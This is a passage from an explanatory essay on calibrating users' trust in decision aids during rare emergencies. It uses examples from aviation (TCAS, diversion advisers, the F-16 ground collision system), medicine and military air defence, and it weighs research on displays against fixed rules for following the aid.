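| All | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The score is exactly right overall, but a user who sees 95% during an emergency will believe advice that is more likely to be wrong than right. She might be better off with no score to reassure her.

Testers could discover a problem this large with very few critical cases. If the score were accurate in emergencies, the chance of four or fewer correct outputs in ten would be about three in a million. Estimating the correct score takes many more cases, because four correct outputs in ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 12% to 74%.

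The software also has to recognise the emergency before it can show a different score. This is easy for a diversion adviser if the pilot selects "engine failure" from a menu. It is much harder for a diagnostic aid when the patient has a rare disease, because recognising the disease is the task it is bad at.

A different kind of score avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how familiar the case is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes a skin-cancer aid that shows both a melanoma score, which estimates how likely melanoma is, and a "reliability score", which compares how the program processes the new image with how it processed similar images in training. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100, but the reliability score was only 11 because the image was unlike those the aid had been trained on.

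A familiarity score can warn about a kind of case that nobody has tested, which makes it attractive for rare emergencies. However, an aid may still classify an unfamiliar image easily, or misclassify one that only looks familiar. The score also can't reflect facts missing from the aid's data, such as an airport closure when a diversion adviser has no information on closures. The skin-cancer study doesn't show how much its reliability score helped, because every participant saw it.

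### Graded warnings and published error rates

A warning system can show its uncertainty by giving different warnings for different levels of risk. The earlier aid gave 5,094 warnings, of which 99 were true. Suppose it instead gave 594 urgent warnings, 89 of them true, and 4,500 cautions, 10 of them true. An urgent warning would then be right 15% of the time and a caution about 0.2%, compared with 2% when all warnings were the same.

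Whether grading the warnings helps depends on how much worse it is to miss a true event than to respond needlessly. If missing one is 100 times as bad, people should respond when the chance of danger is above about 1%. They should then act on the urgent warnings and ignore the cautions, which avoids 4,490 needless responses but misses 10 events. If missing one is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and they should act on the cautions too. In that case, grading the warnings doesn't change what people should do, and it may do harm by making the cautions seem safe to ignore.

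Cautions are more useful when they call for a less burdensome response. TCAS does this by issuing a traffic advisory before any resolution advisory. In the example where the event is 100 times as bad, a caution that signals a 0.2% chance of danger justifies a look if looking is a tenth as burdensome as the full response and would reveal the danger.

Designers can also publish an aid's error rates and leave users to judge each warning. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people from a Canadian university. Participants searched sonar images for naval mines while an aid drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The aid was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but the balance of errors differed. At one setting it gave false alarms on 12% of the images without a mine and missed 22% of the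 mines, and at the other it gave false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Half the participants knew which setting was in use and its false alarm rate.

Informed participants trusted the aid more at both settings. Their own tendency to report a mine stayed about the same, whereas uninformed participants reported mines more readily when the aid did. But the information did not significantly improve their ability to tell mines from harmless objects. Overall, participants judged 81% to 82% of images correctly with the aid, and 84% in a later block without it.

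More trust is better calibration only if the participants had trusted the aid too little before, and the experiment can't show that they had. The aid was equally accurate at both settings, so trusting it equally was reasonable. Information about errors does seem to have made participants less inclined to copy the aid, which is a modest benefit.

A false alarm rate is also easy to misunderstand. The instructions, as printed in the article, told participants to expect false alarms on 12% or 24% of trials. Those rates applied only to images without a mine, half of the total, so false alarms actually occurred on 6% or 12% of all trials.

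The larger problem is the base rate. Half the images in the experiment contained a mine, so 87% of the aid's warnings were true at the setting with fewer false alarms. If one image in 1,000 had contained a mine, fewer than 1% of the warnings would have been true. Knocton and colleagues suggest studying displays of the predictive value instead. These would be more useful only if they used the base rate of the waters the ship is in.

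### Stated limits

Telling users where an aid is weak requires some understanding of how it works, but no statistics on critical cases. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this approach on 418 people in the United Kingdom without special medical training. Each person rated the skin-cancer aid's predictions for 15 images. Beforehand, some saw examples in which rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph greatly changed the prediction, although the patient's skin was the same. Others saw only examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

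The statement of limits had small and inconsistent effects on how people rated individual predictions. It had no reliable effect on their overall trust in the aid after the researchers controlled for differences such as people's general readiness to trust AI. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 images. This is unsurprising, because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

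The researchers conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Differences between the five sets of images explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's case-by-case trust and the aid's actual performance, and the introductions explained a further 3%. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. The aid performed better on some sets than on others, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical trust ratings. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

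The statement may have had so little effect partly because of its content. Someone who knows that blurring can change a prediction still can't tell whether the prediction in front of them is fragile. But a pilot who knows that a diversion adviser has no traffic data can at least consider whether traffic matters on this flight.

### Displays that respond to the user's trust

Some researchers propose changing the display according to how much the user trusts the aid. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients. For each patient, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the aid's, made a final choice, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the aid's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct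 diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then added explanations that depended on the last rating. The display showed reasons for the aid's answer if the rating was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong if it was above 8. Both changes improved decisions among doctors and laypeople answering science questions.

The benefit also appeared when a real language model replaced the simulated aid, in a comparison of 30 people with the adaptive display and 30 without it. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of the model's correct answers with the adaptive display and 65% without it. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong answers instead of 56%. (These figures cover only questions on which the person had first disagreed with the model.)

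Showing the explanations every time was generally less helpful, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. A forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced mistakes. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people whose trust was low.

These results are useful for an aid that people consult many times a day, but the display responds to the user's level of trust and gives no new evidence about how reliable the advice is in the case at hand. A doctor with low trust sees an argument for the aid's diagnosis whether the diagnosis is right or wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust can also be justified if the aid is much more accurate than the user.

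Emergencies make this worse because the user's trust comes from routine use. A pilot who trusts a diversion adviser after years of good weather reports would see reasons to doubt its recommendation even when it was correct. After a collision advisory, a ten-second pause would use up 29% to 67% of the time available.

The display also needs an estimate of how much the user trusts the aid, and a busy doctor won't rate that trust after every patient. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from the aid's past record, such as counting how often it had been right in the last five cases. The estimates correlated only 0.25 to 0.51 with the trust people reported. None scored above 0.5 at detecting moments of high or low trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed moments and false detections.

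Even accurate trust ratings may not predict what a particular user will do. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how much 300 people reported trusting an aid and whether they followed its advice. Srinivasan and Thomason report much stronger correlations, but they first pooled everyone's decisions at each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals.

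### Supporting the pilot's own reasoning

If users depend too much on recommendations, designers could protect the user's own reasoning instead of trying to correct their trust. A simple method is to make people decide before they see the advice, but it is not a dependable safeguard. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced the share of bad advice people accepted. In a later study by Spillner and colleagues, participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, with an aid that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Those who had to answer first followed more of its wrong advice.

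Another method is to leave out the recommendation and help the user gather information. Zhang and colleagues developed this idea for flight diversions in interviews with eight pilots. One pilot described a flight to Hamburg that could not land there. Hanover was his planned alternative, but he expected much of Hamburg's traffic to go there too, which could have left him circling with little fuel and no other choice. He landed at an airport along the route instead.

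In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues tested this scenario with 32 professional pilots, who flew a simulated Airbus A320 with a diversion adviser on a tablet. The adviser had four versions, all of which showed a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance. The first showed only the table. The second also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third gave no recommendations but highlighted possible problems, such as a wet runway, from normal flight onwards. The fourth highlighted problems in normal flight and recommended airports in the emergency.

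In the Hamburg scenario, a power cut closed the airport about an hour before landing, and the adviser recommended Hanover because the adviser had no data on traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the adviser used only the information in the table.

| Version of the adviser | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover |
|---|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
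| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Hints, no recommendations | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

Pilots who saw only recommendations were significantly more likely to overlook the traffic than those who saw the plain table. Six of the eight failed to take the adviser's limit into account, which is worrying because they were professionals who knew about the limit and were under no time pressure. The other differences are less certain. Two groups of eight would show a difference as large as 6 against 3 by chance about 30% of the time, so the experiment can't establish that hints are safer than recommendations.

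The hints also introduced a bias. When the display marked a slightly wet runway at Berlin in red, many pilots found the red hard to ignore, although they considered the runway safe. One said it had made him look more closely at Hanover. Pilots who saw only the plain table mentioned the runway briefly or not at all. Designers judge what matters when they choose what to colour red, and their choice can steer a pilot almost as a recommendation does.

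Zhang and colleagues also examined whether using the adviser in normal flight prepares pilots for an emergency. In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and the European mainland. Half of the 16 pilots with hints had already planned where to go if they needed to land quickly, and used that plan. Pilots who had hints and then a recommendation decided about 80 seconds faster than those with only a recommendation, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many in the faster group had already settled on Casablanca, and the recommendation confirmed their choice.

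Normal use helped when the emergency resembled what the pilots had imagined. The preparation was much less useful in the other two scenarios, where only 2 of the 16 visibly used a plan they had made in advance. After an engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, then had to reorient themselves because the aircraft had moved. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared for an urgent landing but needed a convenient airport near their destination.

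Each scenario began a couple of minutes before the emergency, so the experiment tested planning during a single flight, not the effects of years of routine use. The pilots also flew alone, without a colleague who might have mentioned the traffic.

The pilots' questions suggest a better display. Seventeen of the 32 wanted to know what the adviser took into account, for example whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. Only three asked why it recommended a particular airport. One pilot proposed an extra column that pilots could fill in for factors the system did not cover. An empty column headed "traffic" would remind pilots, when it mattered, that the adviser had not considered traffic.

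### Information about the emergency itself

The designs differ greatly in how much information they contain that is specific to the emergency. A display can contain none and still be accurate, easy to read and popular with its users.

| Display | What it shows | Does it carry information about the critical case? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | How likely the advice is to be right | Only if designers have checked the score on similar critical cases |
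| Familiarity score | How closely the case resembles the training data | Yes, except for facts missing from the data |
| Graded warning | How strong the signs of danger are | Yes, but the stated likelihood may come from routine data |
| Published error rate | How often the aid has been wrong | No, unless there is a separate rate for critical cases |
| Stated limit | Where the aid is weak | Yes, if the user can see that the limit applies |
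| Trust-adaptive display | Arguments or a pause, chosen by the user's trust | No |
| Hints | Possible problems with each option | Yes, for the factors the system covers |

The Hamburg scenario is a hard test for most of these displays. A confidence score based on weather, runways and fuel would probably have been high for Hanover, and nothing in those data would have looked unfamiliar. The hints covered the wet runway but not the traffic. The pilots had been told before the flight that the aid did not check arriving traffic, but they had to remember this an hour from landing. A line beside the recommendation reading "arriving traffic not checked" would have given them that fact when they needed it. Researchers could test whether the timing makes the difference by repeating the scenario with that line for half the pilots and only the earlier briefing for the rest.

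## Settling in advance whether the aid is followed

However good a display is, a pilot still has to weigh what it shows during the emergency. Her airline or its regulator could instead decide beforehand whether pilots follow the aid. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A single user meets too few critical cases to learn how reliable the aid is in them.
2. An organisation can learn more, from many users' pooled records and from tests.
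3. In an emergency the user has no time to judge the advice.
4. Therefore the organisation should decide beforehand, either by ordering users to follow the aid or by letting it act automatically.

The first premise is the most secure. In the busy airspace of western and central Europe, aircraft receive about one TCAS resolution advisory per 7,250 flight hours, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). A pilot who flies 700 hours a year there would expect one about every ten years. The other two premises hold only for some aids.

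Even if all three hold, the conclusion follows only if users would do worse by judging for themselves. Suppose an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 critical cases, and a user who judges for herself rejects half of its wrong advice but also a tenth of its right advice. She would make 120 errors, by following 25 pieces of wrong advice and rejecting 95 pieces of right advice. If she always followed the aid, she would make 50. If the aid were right in only 600 cases, she would make 260 errors by judging for herself and 400 by always following it.

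In general, let r be the aid's reliability in critical cases, a the share of its wrong advice that the user overrules, and b the share of its right advice that she overrules. Obedience produces fewer errors when

a / b < r / (1 − r).

If an aid is right 95% of the time, letting the user overrule it improves outcomes only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overrule wrong advice as right advice. If the aid is right 60% of the time, the ratio need only exceed 1.5. These thresholds assume that all errors do equal harm and that overruling wrong advice always leads to the right action. For a collision warning, rejecting a correct advisory is usually far worse than making a needless climb, so the true threshold is usually higher.

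### Two crews with different plans

When two TCAS-equipped aircraft both receive resolution advisories, their systems coordinate by radio to make the advisories compatible, for example a climb for one and a descent for the other. A crew that doesn't respond to its advisory also weakens the other crew's protection, because the other aircraft's system has less freedom to change its advice than it would against an aircraft without TCAS. EUROCONTROL warns that the other aircraft may be less protected than if the unresponsive crew had carried no TCAS.

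The controller at Überlingen wanted the Boeing to stay level while the Tupolev descended. Either his plan or the one that the two TCAS units had coordinated would probably have kept the aircraft apart, but the Tupolev crew followed his and the Boeing crew followed the TCAS plan, so both descended.

The argument above leaves out this reason for obedience. A captain with excellent judgement can still cause a collision if the other crew expects him to do something else. The reason applies only when both aircraft receive an advisory, which happened in 170 of the 1,072 European encounters that EUROCONTROL analysed. In the others, the case for obedience depends on whether pilots can judge an advisory for themselves.

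EUROCONTROL argues that pilots can't judge during the flight whether a collision-avoidance advisory is unnecessary. The aircraft a pilot sees may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and only later analysis of the data can reliably show whether it was needed. Over two-thirds of European advisories come while the aircraft are still as far apart as air traffic control requires, so many look needless at the time.

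After Überlingen, the international rules became explicit. A pilot must follow the advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre against it. If a controller's instruction conflicts with the advisory, the pilot replies that they are unable to comply because of TCAS. A controller who knows about the advisory must not try to change the aircraft's path.

Engineers also changed the software. Version 7.1 is better at reversing an advisory when both aircraft are moving in the same vertical direction, as they were at Überlingen. Europe has required it on larger turbine aircraft since December 2015, and a 2025 EU regulation also accepts a newer system, ACAS Xa.

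In a study that EUROCONTROL cites, TCAS version 7.1 reduced the risk of collision to 4.9% of the risk without it, provided pilots followed its advisories. Such a ratio has to count collisions that TCAS would cause as well as those it would fail to prevent. The estimate comes from simulated encounters and leaves out failures such as poor tracking of the other aircraft. But even if the true figure were several times higher, a pilot would need very good judgement to do better than by following the advisories.

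### How often crews obey

The most recent detailed figures on compliance come from radar recordings made in the late 2010s. Michalski and Drozdowski assessed each response eight seconds after the advisory, to allow time for the pilot to react and the aircraft to change course.

| Advisory | Followed | Too weak | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb (148) | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
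| Descend (122) | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off (624) | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All (894) | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

By a stricter measure that made no allowance for reaction time, pilots followed only 38% of advisories and did the opposite in 34%. Most of those "opposite" responses were probably just slow, because an aircraft climbing fast when told to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, even if its pilot is responding.

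The results for climb and descend advisories are the most worrying, because about a quarter of crews did not respond at all. The better result for level-off advisories may overstate how often pilots follow them, because these advisories typically occur when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude, where it would have levelled off anyway.

Radar can't show why a crew didn't comply, but an earlier survey gives some indication. In 2017, EUROCONTROL and the airlines' association IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries about how often crews didn't follow advisories. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, about 36% had experienced an advisory in the previous five years, and about 15% of those had been involved in an event where the crew didn't follow one as instructed. EUROCONTROL and IATA's leaflet *TCAS RA Not Followed* instead gives 15% as the share of advisories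 that weren't followed. The most common reason in the leaflet for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft.

The survey figure is far below the 45% of responses that were incorrect according to radar data. Pilots may have been reluctant to admit mistakes, but many may also not have known that they climbed too slowly. A rule can remove a pilot's doubt about whether to climb, but she still needs to practise the manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL and IATA recommend regular simulator training with realistic scenarios that pilots don't know about in advance. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that a training programme improved compliance, whereas changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

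Better design can also give pilots fewer advisories to follow and make safety depend less on perfect obedience. In European simulations, ACAS Xa issued about 60% fewer advisories than TCAS and gave about 47% more safety benefit when one of the two pilots did not follow the advisory.

### Letting the system act

An organisation that can't get users to follow an aid reliably could let the system carry out its own advice. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly a TCAS advisory while the crew monitors it. About a third of A320-family aircraft and of A330s were using it in September 2021.

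Automating the response doesn't guarantee compliance, though. In Pritchett and Fleming's study, pilots fully complied in 68% of runs, and an automatic response increased full compliance. But the automatic response greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during a crossing climb, in which the aircraft has to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Pilots may have intervened because climbing towards another aircraft looks wrong, but the published summary doesn't give the reason.

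The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System goes further, taking control without waiting for the pilot's decision. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented, too focused on a target to notice the ground, or unconscious from high acceleration and so unable to follow a warning however much they trust it.

The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path is about to come too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

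TCAS has to warn early enough for a pilot to respond, and its standard procedure allows five seconds to begin an initial manoeuvre. A ground-collision system that acts by itself doesn't have to allow for human reaction time, so it can wait until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. Few dives that get that far are harmless, so most activations are necessary even though such emergencies are very rare. An earlier threshold would interrupt fighter pilots who dive and fly low on purpose. Waiting leaves only a small margin for errors in the terrain map or the predicted path.

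Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues studied F-16 pilots' trust in the system through interviews and surveys. Pilots generally trusted it, partly because they knew it had saved lives, but many kept a healthy scepticism. Less experienced pilots trusted it about as much as experienced ones but showed more potential for complacency. The researchers also found that a display cue that an activation was near could change how pilots flew.

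So pilots who have never needed the system can learn from other pilots' emergencies. But stories of successful rescues don't show how often the system would fail to act. The interviews and surveys also recorded what pilots said, so they are better evidence of attitudes than of whether pilots fly lower or less carefully because they have the system.

### One kind of technology, two policies

Organisations don't always use what they could learn about an aid to write a good rule for when to follow it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, help identify them and can fire automatically unless a person intervenes.

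The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for its Patriot missile system, and critics said that the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person had confirmed the engagement. The operators could have refused, but their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

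The Navy gave people a larger role. Several sailors help to identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported that it was military and descending.

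These cases show that an organisation can use training and default settings to set how much users depend on an aid, whatever the individual users have experienced. They can't show which policy is safer, because there are only a few of them, nobody has compared them with the number of correct decisions, and the manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster.

Patriot also shows how a sensible rule can be applied too broadly. Operators have very little time to decide about a ballistic missile, as the Army's guidance noted. That is a good reason to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, but a weaker reason to trust the system when it classifies an aircraft. A government review of the 2003 incidents found that Patriot's operating philosophy and procedures did not suit the mission.

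### When the rule meets an unforeseen case

People who write a rule can include exceptions for the dangers they foresee. Pilots must put a stall, wind shear or ground proximity warning ahead of a collision advisory, because avoiding another aircraft doesn't help if the manoeuvre makes them crash into the ground. TCAS helps enforce this order by withholding resolution advisories during a ground or wind shear warning and for ten seconds afterwards.

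But jamming or falsifying satellite navigation signals can set off a ground warning in an aircraft cruising far above any terrain. TCAS then stops giving resolution advisories, although the aircraft is in no danger of hitting the ground. Giving ground warnings priority is right when they are genuine, but a false one removes protection against collisions with other aircraft.

TCAS can also treat the aircraft's own radio replies as those of another aircraft and issue an advisory to avoid it. The crew can't tell a false advisory from a real one, so they must follow it. This rule makes sense as long as such faults are rare and a needless manoeuvre is usually harmless. Someone therefore has to investigate suspicious advisories and change the equipment or the rule if faults become common.

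An exception to the rule works better if users can quickly recognise when it applies. For example, "obey unless the stall warning sounds" is much easier to apply than "obey unless the advice seems wrong". Letting users break the rule whenever a case seems unusual would not solve the problem, because most emergencies seem unusual to the person in them.

A rule should also change who is responsible. When a crew leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping the aircraft involved apart. By the same reasoning, if a pilot correctly follows a false advisory, the blame should fall on the people who approved the aid and wrote the rule rather than on the pilot, since they had the time and evidence to judge it. Otherwise an organisation could take away users' discretion and still blame them when the aid fails, as might happen to a Patriot operator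 whose training discouraged him from questioning the system.

### Trust and the off switch

F-16 pilots can override the ground collision avoidance system or switch it off, so its protection depends on their trust even though it acts automatically. A pilot who has had several needless activations might disable it before a low-level flight and have no protection if she is about to hit the ground. Preventing needless activations avoids disturbing her flying and also gives her less reason to turn the system off.

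An aid can also be off for reasons other than distrust. EUROCONTROL found that TCAS was out of service on about 1.4% of flights in core European airspace, and the rules permit this for a limited time. On another 0.6% of flights, it was in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no resolution advisories. EUROCONTROL believes that most of those crews had selected this mode by mistake. A clear indication of the mode in the cockpit would help them more than trying to raise their trust.

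### Where a fixed rule is better

A fixed rule is better than individual judgement when the organisation has good evidence from the relevant critical cases and users can't reliably tell right advice from wrong in the time they have. The argument for a rule is stronger if other people depend on a predictable response, or if following wrong advice does little harm. Four aids meet these conditions to very different degrees.

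| Aid | Time to judge | What the user may know that is missing from the aid's data | Suitable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 15 to 35 seconds | Little that is dependable, even if another aircraft is in sight | Obey, with a few stated exceptions |
| F-16 ground collision system | Almost none | Usually nothing, because the pilot is unconscious or unaware of the danger | Automatic action, with an override |
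| Diversion adviser | Often several minutes | Traffic, a new closure, a passenger's condition | The crew decides |
| Diagnostic aid for rare diseases | Minutes to days | The patient's history and the doctor's own examination | A rule for further tests, with treatment left to the doctor |

In the simulated flight to Hamburg, a rule to follow the diversion adviser would have sent every crew to Hanover, including those who had thought of the traffic. An airline could still make a narrower rule, such as one requiring crews to ask air traffic control about arriving traffic before accepting a recommendation.

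A hospital could also settle in advance how doctors respond to a sepsis alert that is correct only 2% of the time. Requiring them to treat every patient who triggers it would expose many to drugs they don't need. Requiring a bedside check after every alert might be worthwhile, because the check is quick and a missed case can be fatal. Doctors would not have to decide each time whether they trusted the alert enough to look at the patient, and they could base treatment on what they found.
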